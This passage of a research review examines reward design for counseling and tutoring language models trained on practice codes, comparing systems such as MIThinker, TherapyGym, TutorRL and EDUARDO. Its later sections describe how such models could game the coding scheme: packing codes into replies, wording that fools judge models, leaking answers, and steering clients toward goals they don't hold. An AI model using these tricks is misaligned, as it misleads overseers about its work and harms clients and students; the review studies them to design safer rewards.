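But each added condition multiplies the number of codes. Thirteen tutoring moves, three levels of recent failure and two levels of prior knowledge would already make 78, and many would be too rare for coders to learn. Counts also miss some important conditions, such as whether a client has privately decided to change. Codes for timing are also risky if training adds up scores across turns. If hints earned the most points after three failures, a tutor model could gain by setting a problem that was too hard and waiting for the student to fail. Under myopic training, only the score for that turn would reward setting the problem.

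The remaining option is for coders to approve a sequence of turns. They can then judge things that don't exist in a single turn, such as whether a counselor balances questions with reflections, or builds trust before softening sustain talk, as in the Rounder session. Farquhar and colleagues describe a related compromise, in which training counts rewards for a limited number of steps ahead and relies on approval for anything beyond that. They recommend making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

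Scoring longer sequences gives up some of the protection of myopic training. If a coder scores five turns together, the model can use the first four to prepare the client for the fifth, and the coder will have seen how the client responded along the way. A developer would also get only 8 scores from a 40-turn conversation. To keep the client's responses out of the score, the model could describe its plan for the next few turns and the coder could approve it in advance. But the model could then raise its score with a persuasive plan, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting a model explain its actions can make single-step hacking more likely.

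For most turns, a coder who knows the history is the best choice, because the score can then change with the client's situation while training stays myopic. Codes for timing make sense when the relevant condition is easy to count, such as failed attempts. Scoring sequences is worth the added risk only for skills that coders can't recognize in one turn. Three turns will often be enough to see whether a tutor broke a problem into steps or a counselor followed up a client's first mention of change.

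## Models trained on practice codes

Researchers have trained several counseling and tutoring models on scores for good practice, but seldom one turn at a time. Most of the recent systems give one score to a whole conversation. The main recent exception trains turn by turn, but a practice code supplies only a small part of its reward.

### Early systems scored single replies

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards facilitating empathic conversations in online mental health support*, built PARTNER, which rewrites the replies that volunteers post to people seeking support online. A classifier trained on human labels scored each reply for empathy. It looked for warmth, an interpretation of the person's feelings and an attempt to explore them further. The reward combined the gain in empathy with three other terms:

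reward = w₁ × (empathy after − empathy before) + w₂ × fluency + w₃ × coherence + w₄ × specificity

The specificity term discourages the model from adding the same sympathetic sentence to every reply. PARTNER's replies were more empathic and more specific than those from the other methods tested. Each training episode ended with the rewritten reply, so nothing the person said afterwards could affect the reward.

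Min and colleagues (2024) used a reward closer to the MITI in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*. Their model writes a reflection in response to what a client has said. Automatic scorers rate its reflection quality, fluency and coherence, and the reward is a weighted sum of the three scores. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights based on which settings have worked so far. This method did better than the fixed and adaptive weightings they compared it with.

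Both systems are fully myopic, and they teach a model how to write a certain kind of reply but not when to write one. A model that only produces reflections never has to decide whether a question would be better.

### MIThinker plans one turn at a time

In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make that decision. Before each counselor turn, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model writes a private note. In the note, it assesses the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust in the counselor, then picks one of eight strategies, such as an open question, a complex reflection or advice. A larger general-purpose model reads the note and writes the reply. The researchers call the combined counselor MindfulMI. The eight strategies do not include affirming, seeking collaboration or emphasizing autonomy, the MITI's three MI-adherent codes.

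The training material came from AnnoMI, a public collection of motivational interviewing transcripts in which experts have labeled what the counselor does. The researchers used 90 high-quality sessions for training. For each counselor turn, a language model saw the real reply and its strategy label, then wrote notes that could have led to that reply. The researchers kept a note if it helped GPT-4o write something closer in meaning to the real reply than GPT-4o managed without it. The small model first learned to imitate these notes, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

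reward = format + alignment + reasonableness

Format is 1 if the note contains all the required parts and 0 otherwise. Reasonableness is a number between 0 and 1 from a general-purpose reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Alignment is where the practice code comes in:

alignment = (strategy match + number of matching client assessments) / 6

The strategy match is 1 if the note's strategy is the same as the human counselor's and 0 if it isn't, and it adds at most 1/6 of a point to a reward that can reach 3. Suppose a note has the right format, the right strategy, three of the five client assessments right and a reasonableness of 0.7. Its reward is 1 + 4/6 + 0.7, or about 2.37. If the same note had the wrong strategy but was more convincing, with a reasonableness of 0.9, its reward would be 2.40.

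Training stops at the note, so the reward depends on neither the finished reply nor the client's answer to it. This makes it myopic training in the strict sense. No coder has to judge the model's choice, because the standard is the human counselor's choice. That makes the reward inexpensive, but the model gets no strategy point for choosing a different strategy that an expert would have approved. Yang and colleagues stress that several replies can be good at the same moment.

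#### Reflections compared with human sessions

The researchers evaluated the counselor by having it talk to clients simulated by GPT-4o and using a classifier to code every reply. The table shows results for counselors that used GPT-4o to write their replies and for the human sessions in AnnoMI. The last column is approximate because it is the product of the two columns before it.

| Counselor | Reflections per question | Percent complex reflections | Complex reflections per 100 questions |
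|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, high-quality sessions | 1.28 | 51% | 66 |
| Humans, low-quality sessions | 0.34 | 14% | 5 |
| Simple prompt | 0.28 | 19% | 5 |
| Prompt to name a strategy first | 0.32 | 75% | 24 |
| Prompt with retrieved rules | 0.47 | 85% | 40 |
| CAMI, a system of several prompted modules | 0.76 | 79% | 60 |
| MindfulMI, imitation only | 1.11 | 74% | 82 |
| MindfulMI, imitation and reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 63% | 74 |

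Three of the prompted counselors have a far higher share of complex reflections than the human counselors, and all three pass the MITI's threshold for good practice. But they ask many more questions than they make reflections. For the counselor that names a strategy first, 75% of reflections are complex, yet it makes fewer than half as many complex reflections per question as the good human counselors. The health care professionals studied by Reger and colleagues showed a milder form of this pattern before training.

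MindfulMI comes closest to the human ratio of reflections to questions. Reinforcement learning also lowered its share of complex reflections from 74% to 63%, closer to the human share of 51%. The form of the reward may explain this, because a model that earns a point for matching a good counselor's choice gains no reward by exceeding that counselor's rate.

Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, though. Imitation raised the ratio from 0.28 with a simple prompt to 1.11, and reinforcement learning then added 0.06. The classifier was just over 70% accurate on a separate set of labeled replies, so a difference that small could come from coding errors. The pattern was similar when Llama 3 wrote the replies. Imitation produced a ratio of 1.04, and reinforcement learning raised it to 1.13.

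GPT-4o also gave each session the four MITI global scores. MindfulMI averaged between 3.07 and 3.17 on each, and reinforcement learning added less than 0.1 to any score. Good human sessions averaged about 4 and poor ones about 2, so Yang and colleagues are generous in describing MindfulMI's scores as comparable to those of human counselors in high-quality sessions. MindfulMI would meet the MITI's threshold for fair practice on the technical score but not on the relational one.

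With MindfulMI, 47% of 190 simulated clients ended up motivated to change, compared with 32% for the simple prompt and 53% for CAMI, which took about seven times as long to produce each turn. The researchers give no success rate for the imitation-only version, so the reward's contribution to the 47% is unknown.

### TherapyGym scores whole sessions

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a cognitive behavioral therapist model on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). Raters apply that scale to a session, so the researchers scored whole dialogues. Each dialogue had ten turns, five from the model and five from a simulated patient, a length they compare to 10 or 15 minutes of online therapy.

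Qwen3-4B, a small open model, played the therapist. Another small model, Gemma3-4B, played patients from a bank of about 13,000 profiles that described their history, beliefs and ways of coping. After each dialogue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the CTRS instructions to score the items from 0 to 6. It also checked the transcript for four safety failures: giving medication advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious trouble functioning in daily life.

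The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs from the same starting point and makes the better ones more likely. Here the model held four dialogues with the same patient. If one scored above the others, training reinforced every therapist turn in it equally, including any poor ones. Unlike in myopic training, an early turn therefore shared the credit for everything that came later.

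#### Which items the judge could score

To test the judge, two licensed practitioners, both co-authors, rated 116 dialogues from various language models between them. Both rated 23 of the dialogues, and the agreement figures in the table come from those 23. The researchers dropped two items from the reward because agreement was too low. The last two columns show the practitioners' ratings of the therapist before and after training, divided by 6 so they run from 0 to 1.

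| CTRS item | Agreement between practitioners (Krippendorff's alpha) | Judge's rank correlation with practitioners | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
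| Pacing | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Focus on key thoughts or behaviors | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Strategy for change | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Homework | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | dropped | – | – |
| Application of techniques | 0.35 | dropped | – | – |

The researchers dropped guided discovery, the item about helping patients reach their own conclusions, which many therapists would consider central. They kept interpersonal effectiveness, whose alpha of 0.37 was only just above the cutoff. These estimates are rough because they come from 23 dialogues. The 95% interval for agenda extends about 0.31 in either direction, so a second sample could easily have led the researchers to drop different items.

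The judge's average correlation with the practitioners was 0.56, close to the 0.58 between the practitioners themselves. This statistic only compares raters' rankings of the dialogues, so a judge can do well on it while scoring every dialogue too high. The test dialogues also came from seven models of very different ability, whereas in training the judge had to rank four attempts by the same model, which is harder.

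#### The reward and its safety penalty

The published formula is

reward = sum of (item score / 6) over nine items − 0.1 × number of safety failures

Read literally, the reward is a sum, so one more point on any item adds 0.17, and the model could offset an unaddressed suicide risk by setting a slightly better agenda. But Huang and colleagues also describe the reward as a weighted average. If they averaged the nine items, a point on one item would add only about 0.02, and each safety failure would cancel out more than five such points. Averaging fits their results better. They report that a penalty of 0.2 often made the reward negative early in training. The untrained model averaged 0.16 on the items and had about 1.5 failures per dialogue, so that penalty would make its reward negative with averaging but not with a sum. A developer who wanted to copy the method would first need to find out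 which version they used.

According to the judge, the average failure rate across the four categories fell from 0.38 to 0.13 with the penalty but rose to 0.43 without it. Training on skill alone raised the skill scores almost as much as training with the penalty, but the model got no better at noticing a crisis. The practitioners also put the failure rate at 0.38 before training, but at 0.20 after training with the penalty. In their ratings, the model still failed to address a crisis in a fifth of the dialogues, and its handling of abuse didn't improve. The difference between the judge's and practitioners' ratings after training could be chance, with 20 dialogues per condition, or an early sign that the model had learned what this judge overlooks.

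#### How far the skill gain holds up

The practitioners' average skill rating rose from 0.15 to 0.57, or from about 0.9 to 3.4 on the scale's own range, where 3 is satisfactory. The judge's scores rose from 0.16 to 0.59. The practitioners didn't know which dialogues came from the trained model, although they may have guessed from the sudden appearance of agendas and homework.

Huang and colleagues ran more checks than most researchers in this area. A clinician from outside the project rated 10 dialogues from each condition, and the average was 0.19 for the untrained model and 0.69 for the trained one. Two other judge models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also gave the trained therapist higher scores, though the levels differed between judges. For the untrained model's dialogues, Claude's average was 0.19 and o3-mini's was 0.44. The improvement also held with two patient simulators that the researchers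 hadn't used in training, and the judge's scores rose even on the two items they had left out of the reward.

The researchers also tested whether superficial changes could raise the judge's scores. They took 320 sessions and rewrote two or three therapist turns in each, either inserting CBT terms or making the turns longer and smoother. Inserting terms raised the number of recognizable CBT phrases per session from 1.9 to 6.4, but the average score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. The longer versions averaged 0.227. This rules out two simple tricks, but the researchers acknowledge that it is weaker evidence about what a model would find after thousands of attempts to raise its score with the same judge.

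In another check, the judge gave an average of 0.41 to 110 high-quality human sessions and 0.13 to 23 low-quality ones. Huang and colleagues describe these as real clinician-led sessions, but they come from AnnoMI, which Yang and colleagues describe as staged demonstrations by trained actors. This makes the check weaker than it looks, because an actor showing how not to counsel someone is easier to mark down than an ordinary therapist doing poorly.

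The weak starting prompt also makes the gain look larger. The therapist model was told only to act as a professional CBT therapist online and to be colloquial and concise, so little in the prompt would lead it to set an agenda. When the researchers used software to improve the prompt and left the model unchanged, the judge's average score on the nine items rose from 0.23 to 0.49. Reinforcement learning reached 0.59 in the same comparison, so a better prompt alone achieved nearly three-quarters of that improvement.

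Every patient in training and in the before-and-after tests was a language model. Huang and colleagues didn't measure symptoms in real people, and they say their results don't establish clinical effectiveness.

### Tutors trained on whole dialogues

Tutoring has one advantage over therapy for this kind of research, because a simulated student can take a test. Researchers have given different weight to test results and practice codes.

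#### TutorRL balances solving against telling

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor, later known as TutorRL, to help a simulated student with math problems. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, a model that often gets such problems wrong. After a dialogue of up to 16 turns, the student attempted the problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. A judge model read the dialogue too, checking whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful in a teacherly way. The reward was

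reward = student's solve rate − λ × (1 if any judgment was unfavorable, otherwise 0)

The two parts of the reward conflict because a tutor can raise the solve rate to nearly 100% by stating the answer, so λ has to be large enough to discourage this. With λ at 0.5, stating the answer gives a reward of about 0.5, and a tutor that only gives hints scores higher if the student then solves the problem more than half the time. The researchers trained a separate model at each of several values of λ.

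| Penalty λ | Gain in student's solve rate, in points | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty for telling students the answer, the tutor learned to do so. A penalty of 1.5 nearly stopped this but lowered the solve rate by 15 points. Results for penalties in between don't follow a smooth trend, so a developer couldn't rely on the exact setting.

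In another version, the closest to training a tutor on a practice code alone, the researchers removed the solve rate from the reward and kept only the judge's approval. That tutor gave away the solution in 3.4% of dialogues, but the student gained only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model. The comparison favors the untrained model, because the student could copy any answer it gave away, but the small gain still suggests that a tutor can satisfy a judge of good teaching without helping the student much.

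#### PEARL scores eight qualities

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases more of the reward on practice codes. Its judge model reads a complete tutoring dialogue and scores it on eight dimensions, including accuracy, not leaking the answer, Socratic guidance, adapting to the student and emotional support. The judge also receives a record of what the simulated student currently understands, so it can assess whether the help suited the student. An unfinished dialogue receives no reward on any dimension.

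Adding eight scores together causes a problem. Suppose that, among several dialogues about the same problem, scores for leakage range from 0.1 to 0.9 while scores for emotional support range only from 0.7 to 0.9. The total then mostly reflects leakage, and the model learns little about support. Chang and colleagues instead compare each dimension with its own average and spread in the group:

advantage on dimension k = (score on k − group mean on k) / group standard deviation on k

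They then average the eight results. This gives a quality whose scores vary little the same influence as one whose scores vary a lot, but it can also magnify meaningless differences. To limit that, they first round each score to one of five levels. A small penalty for extra turns discourages needlessly long dialogues but can't move a score out of its level.

The tutor began as a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was trained first to imitate a larger model's tutoring dialogues and then with the reward. A different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the finished tutor. Its average score across the eight dimensions rose from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5.1 and 90.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. About two-thirds of the improvement came from two dimensions: avoiding leakage, which rose from 41.1 to 76.5, and getting students to think about their own thinking (metacognition), which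 rose from 37.0 to 82.6. The score for Socratic guidance, the quality named in the paper's title, rose by only 4.2 points.

Chang and colleagues also report that teachers favored the model in blind comparisons. The model's large gain on metacognition put it ahead of GPT-5.1 and far ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, but both adapted to the student better. This suggests the model may have learned to add reflective questions more reliably than it learned to recognize when a student needed one.

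#### EDUARDO rewards a test on a new problem

Macina and colleagues designed EDUARDO to remove the conflict in TutorRL's reward, where telling the answer raised the solve rate. After a dialogue of up to 22 turns, the same kind of simulated student attempts a different problem that needs the same method. It can see what it wrote during the lesson, but not what the tutor wrote. The gain is

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

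so a student who goes from 28% to 46% has a gain of 0.25. If the solve rate falls, the reward uses the plain difference. A brevity factor reduces positive gains when the tutor writes or reasons at length.

The reward uses practice codes only as two pass-or-fail gates. A judge model checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor didn't give away the solution. Naming the key method before the student has tried anything counts as giving it away. A dialogue that fails either gate gets −0.2, whatever the student learned. Earlier versions of the reward had loopholes. For example, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put it in the part of the conversation the student could still see. The correctness gate now also rejects dialogues in which the tutor dictates the answer.

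The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, raised the simulated student's gain from 0.22 to 0.29. The change in its teaching was more striking. Macina and colleagues ran it on moments from TutorMoments, the benchmark built from teachers' judgments, and a judge model sorted its turns into the benchmark's 13 categories.

| Tutoring move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
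| Asking for an explanation or justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining, modeling or co-solving | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers, steps or corrections | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirmations and check-ins | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The researchers compared this profile with those of leading models prompted with the benchmark's rubric, using a distance that is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with nothing in common. EDUARDO, which had never been given the rubric, was 0.24 from the average of the rubric-prompted models. Other models without the rubric were between 0.28 and 0.43 away. Macina and colleagues conclude that optimizing for learning led to roughly the moves experts recommend.

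That would be good evidence for the experts' codes if the model had started from nothing. But the gates penalize explaining and telling, so the fall in those moves was expected. The tutor's instructions during training also said that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words, which is close to asking the tutor to request justification. It is more interesting that the model mostly settled on questions, because hints and analogies would also have passed the gates.

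The reward left out the benefits of two moves. The share of affirmations hardly changed because a simulated student doesn't need encouragement. Assignments of independent work fell to zero. A teacher withdraws support so that a student can manage alone on later problems, but each training dialogue covered a single problem and ended with the test, so this benefit never counted toward the reward.

#### The same gain with twice as much telling

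The researchers removed parts of the reward one at a time from the 4-billion-parameter version to find out what each part did. A separate scoring model compared the tutor's next reply with the one a human teacher had written at the same point.

| Version | Simulated student's gain | Dialogues that handed over the solution | Replies preferred to the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
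| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem instead of a new one | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, and the measured gain was almost the same (0.25 and 0.23, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals). With the tutor's words hidden, handing over the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower the reward either, so training did not discourage it. A third version, in which the student could still see the tutor's words, is hard to interpret because more than a quarter of the tutor's turns reached the student blank. Each version had only one training run.

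The simulated gain is a poor measure of teaching. Every competent tutor the researchers tested scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and even tutors that gave away the solution in most dialogues reached about 0.13. Much of the gain seems to come from the student model trying similar material again.

Rates of giving away answers are just as hard to compare between studies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model gave away the solution in 29% of dialogues. Macina and colleagues measured 93% for the same model and 83% for TutorRL. They probably counted more kinds of help as giving the solution away, so a low rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was counted.

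### How much of this is turn-level training

The table sorts the systems by how far the reward for a turn looks ahead.

| System | What gets a score | What produces the score | Training horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | One rewritten reply | Empathy classifier and measures of text quality | One reply |
| Min and colleagues' model | One reflection | Automatic scorers | One reply |
| MIThinker | One private planning note | Match with a human counselor's labeled choice, plus a general reward model | One turn |
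| TherapyGym | Session of ten turns | Judge model using nine CTRS items and four safety checks | Whole session |
| TutorRL | Dialogue of up to 16 turns | Student's answers and a judge model | Whole dialogue |
| PEARL | Complete dialogue | Judge model using eight dimensions | Whole dialogue |
| EDUARDO | Dialogue of up to 22 turns | Student's test on a new problem and two gates | Whole dialogue and the test |

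Only the first three are myopic, and together they provide weak evidence for the method. PARTNER and the model by Min and colleagues learned to write better replies of one type. MIThinker learned to choose between types, but it learned mostly by imitation, and the code for the chosen strategy was a minor part of the reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also mention earlier work by Scarlatos and others, who trained math tutors with turn-level rewards based on preferences generated by GPT-4. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues doubt that training on single turns prepares a tutor for a whole conversation.

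The whole-dialogue systems produce the larger gains. They show that a judge model applying a practice code can change how a model counsels or teaches, and in TherapyGym clinicians notice the change. They can't show that the same code would work as a turn-level reward, because whole-dialogue training can credit an early question for what follows even if a coder would have scored that question low. A therapist model trained on session scores could also learn to steer a simulated patient toward whatever makes the session look well structured, and none of the papers report checking for this.

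EDUARDO's loss of independent work points to a possible advantage of scoring single turns. Its horizon was long for this research but still too short to capture a benefit that arrives on the next problem or the next day. An experienced teacher could have given the model credit for withdrawing support as soon as it did so. It is an open question whether teachers' scores would be accurate enough to keep the model withdrawing support and to prevent it from doing so too early.

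A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train two copies of the same base model with the same simulated clients and the same judge, which would score every turn before seeing the client's response. In one copy, each turn would be credited only for its own score. In the other, later scores would also be passed back to earlier turns. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar comparison in their artificial tasks with MONA. Experts who knew neither the training method nor the judge's scores could then compare the two models' conversations. None of the studies of these seven systems includes such a test.

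## How a model could game the coding scheme

A model games a coding scheme when it raises its coded score without helping the client or student. This can happen without any intent, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Sometimes the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing even though coders apply every code correctly. Sometimes a move deserves its code but doesn't suit the moment. Sometimes the coder gives a turn a code it doesn't deserve. A scheme can also work as its designers planned while the counselor steers a client toward a goal the client doesn't hold. A more accurate coder would fix only the miscoded turns, so a developer needs to know which kind of failure is happening.

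### Packing codes into one turn

Suppose a client who is trying to stop drinking on weeknights says, "My daughter asked why I'm always asleep on the couch. I didn't know what to tell her." A counselor could reply in either of these ways:

- Short reply: "You want to be awake for her."
- Packed reply: "You want to be awake for her. It took courage to tell me about that. What you do about the drinking is up to you. Would it be all right if we looked at some options together?"

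The short reply gets one code, Complex Reflection. The packed reply would probably get that code plus Affirm, Emphasizing Autonomy and Seeking Collaboration. The once-per-volley rule limits only repeats of the same code, so at one point per code the packed reply would score 4 and the short one 1. If the reward counted only the MI-adherent codes, which don't include reflections, the packed reply would score 3 and the short one 0.

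The coder has applied the scheme correctly, and each sentence could be good practice on its own. But the client has just said something painful, and the packed reply moves on to options before he can respond. A model that learned this formula would also use it on every turn. Coders stop counting an affirmation that a counselor keeps repeating, but a model can get around this by finding something new to praise each time.

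A few extra words can also turn a penalty into a credit. "You'd sleep better if you stopped drinking on weeknights" is coded as persuasion, which loses a point if the reward subtracts one for each non-adherent code. If the counselor starts with "It's your choice, but", the same advice is coded as Emphasizing Autonomy and Persuade with Permission, for a total of +1. Moyers and colleagues code a very similar sentence about staying in treatment this way. They expect coders to lower the Partnership score if the counselor asks permission for virtually every comment, sounds insincere or doesn't wait for an answer. But Partnership is a global score, so a reward built only from behavior codes lacks this safeguard.

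Language models pack codes into their replies even when they aren't rewarded for it. *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Vainio and colleagues, 2024) describes a physical activity coach built by prompting GPT-4. Trained coders applied the MITI to its conversations with 16 people and found an average of 2.3 different codes per response. Questions made up 32.9% of the codes, information 31.1% and affirmations 13.6%. The chatbot planned a strategy before each reply and chose affirmation for only about 5% of its messages, but the coders' figures imply that roughly 31% of its responses contained an affirmation. One participant said they had "been affirmed quite a few times". The replies were two to three times as long as the users' messages, although the prompt asked for brevity.

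Jörke and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without the planning steps. It gave advice coded as Persuade with Permission in 35% of its responses, compared with 0.6% for GPTCoach. They count that code as consistent with MI, so a reward based on their grouping would give a model credit for this advice. Neither version was gaming the codes, because neither was rewarded for them, but training on such a reward would strengthen the model's existing tendency to give this kind of advice.

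#### What training on a checklist can do

The closest evidence about training comes from models that give medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes small models trained on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a judge model applies to an answer. The reward was the total points across the criteria. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on this kind of checklist from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to test whether an answer made the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral to a doctor in other text.

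The researchers found the incentive without training a model, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore leave out the crucial advice, mention one more item, and get a higher reward. A developer could test a counseling reward in the same way, by adding an unnecessary affirmation to some good turns and deleting the reflection from others.

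A judge model scored the answers on the physicians' criteria, so the size of the drop depends partly on that judge. For creative writing and general dialogue, though, two judge models given no checklist preferred the checklist-trained model's answers.

### A good move at the wrong moment

Suppose a client says, "Wine is the only thing that quiets my head. I do hate the mornings, though." If the counselor replies, "Nothing else gives you that kind of peace," a coder would record a complex reflection. The reply is accurate and well phrased, but it strengthens the client's case for drinking and ignores the reason he just gave for changing.

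Penalizing every reflection of sustain talk wouldn't solve this. In one of the manual's examples, a dieting client complains of constant failure. The counselor reflects the discouragement and suggests that the client might never have tried if they had known how hard it would be. The client answers, "No, I have to do this." Moyers and colleagues wrote the exchange to illustrate a coding rule, so it isn't evidence that such replies usually work. But it shows why a coder who scores the turn before seeing the client's answer has to predict the turn's effect and can't determine it from the wording alone.

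A student might say, "I'm lost. What even is a denominator?" and the tutor might ask, "Why do you think we need a common one?" The question would count as a prompt to explain, one of the high-quality moves in the Tutor CoPilot trial, even though this student doesn't yet know enough to answer it.

Models trained to solve math problems have learned to repeat a good move after it stopped being useful. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models whose reward included one checklist score for the whole solution, which gave credit for visible effort such as checking one's own work. In 48.1% of its attempts at problems from a mathematics competition, the trained model kept rewriting and rechecking steps, often without finishing. A tutor model that earned a point for every "why?" could develop a similar habit. MIThinker's reward avoided this problem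 by comparing the model's choice with a human counselor's, and the model's reflection rates stayed close to human ones.

### Wording that sways the coder

A judge model can also give credit for a move that the turn doesn't contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened as training proceeded. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using one judge model for the reward and a panel of three stronger models to check that judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the judge had newly credited and counted how many of those credits all three panel models rejected.

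When GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, graded medical answers, the panel rejected 39% of its new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% throughout. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, which might have seemed good enough.

Part of the rise to 65% may have occurred because real improvements became rarer, so the judge's random errors made up a larger share of what was new. But the weak judge's overall score also kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. Random errors would not produce that gap, so the model was probably learning what this judge overrated.

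Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrong credits into three types. The counselor turns in the table are invented examples of what each type might look like under the MITI.

| Judge's error | Share of wrong credits | Turn that might get an undeserved code |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of what the criterion requires | 36.0% | "You're doing brilliantly." The judge codes Affirm, although the praise isn't specific. |
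| Treats something unstated as if it were there | 34.6% | "I'm happy with whatever helps." The judge codes Emphasizing Autonomy, although the counselor never says that the decision is the client's. |
| Accepts the right topic in place of the right content | 29.4% | "Evenings are when a lot of people drink." The judge codes a reflection because the client has just mentioned evenings. |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in almost the same proportions. With a better judge, a model therefore gains less reward from these tricks, but they still work. TherapyGym found in a stress test that inserting jargon or padding turns didn't raise its judge's scores, but it didn't test for errors like those in the table.

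Human coders can make the same mistakes, but a judge model's more consistent errors are easier to exploit.

### Change talk toward the wrong goal

The change goal on a MITI coder's form might not be the client's. Suppose an app's developer has recorded the goal as complete abstinence, but a client says, "I'd like to keep it to weekends." The counselor answers, "You already know some days go better without it. What would it be like if every day were one of those?"

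The turn contains a complex reflection and an open question that invites change talk, so a coder using the form would have every reason to approve of it. But the client came for help with drinking less, and the counselor is leading him toward quitting altogether. If he says that quitting might be nice, his answer would count as progress on a measure of change talk.

More accurate coders would make this problem worse, because they would reward movement toward the wrong goal more reliably. Moyers and colleagues point out that a goal of exercising more and eating less might suit someone whose doctor has just warned them about their weight, but not a client with anorexia. To get a 5 for Partnership, a counselor must genuinely negotiate the goals of the session with the client. A turn-level reward could include a similar check. The coder would first decide, from the conversation so far, whether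 the client has accepted the goal, and if not, turns that evoke change talk would earn nothing. The check would fail if the model had already talked the client into agreeing.

### How people perform for the code

Human counselors also learn to produce the outward signs of good practice, as Miller's early trainees did, or to follow a manual's steps before the client is ready. Several MITI rules seem to have been written with such habits in mind. Coders don't count a rote "What do you think of that?" as Seeking Collaboration, and they ignore restatements that introduce a question so that counselors don't get credit for just cueing the client.

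These examples show that people can satisfy a scheme mechanically, but they don't show how much being scored changes a counselor's behavior. A counselor in a trial may know that someone will code a random 20 minutes of a session, but gets feedback only occasionally and usually has other reasons to care about the client. A model, by contrast, gets a score for every turn in training, which reinforces whatever raises that score. Rules strict enough for people may therefore be too loose for a model.

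### What myopic training prevents

Myopic training removes the incentive to use one turn to set up rewards on later ones. For example, a tutor gains nothing by explaining something unclearly so that it can later earn credit for finding where the student is confused.

The packed reply, the badly timed "why?" and the phrase that fools the judge all raise the score immediately, so myopic training doesn't prevent them. The medical and science models each wrote a single answer to a question, with no later turn to plan for, and still learned to raise their scores in ways that made the answers worse.

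Rewarding single turns only partly prevents a model from steering a client toward the wrong goal. A myopic model gains no reward from spending ten turns wearing a client down to earn credit on the eleventh. But if each small push toward abstinence earns a point, the model will keep pushing, and the client will face sustained pressure even though training never rewarded the model for planning it.

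### Changing what earns credit

One defense is to pay for a criterion only the first time a model meets it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, used this idea to train agents on household tasks in a text simulation, shopping on a mock website and answering questions with a search tool. The credit for a step was

credit = sum of the weights of all criteria met now and never before

Over a whole task, these credits can't total more than the combined weight of the criteria, so a tenth repetition earns nothing. Summed rewards give a model an incentive to prolong a conversation, and this cap would remove it.

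The researchers combined this credit with an ordinary score for each step, which also penalized invalid actions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 92.0% of household tasks with 80% of the weight on new criteria, and in 88.3% with all the weight on them. The second setting also removed the penalties, so the result doesn't show whether the model needed the penalties or the repeated credit. The training also counted later rewards, and the researchers didn't test for gaming.

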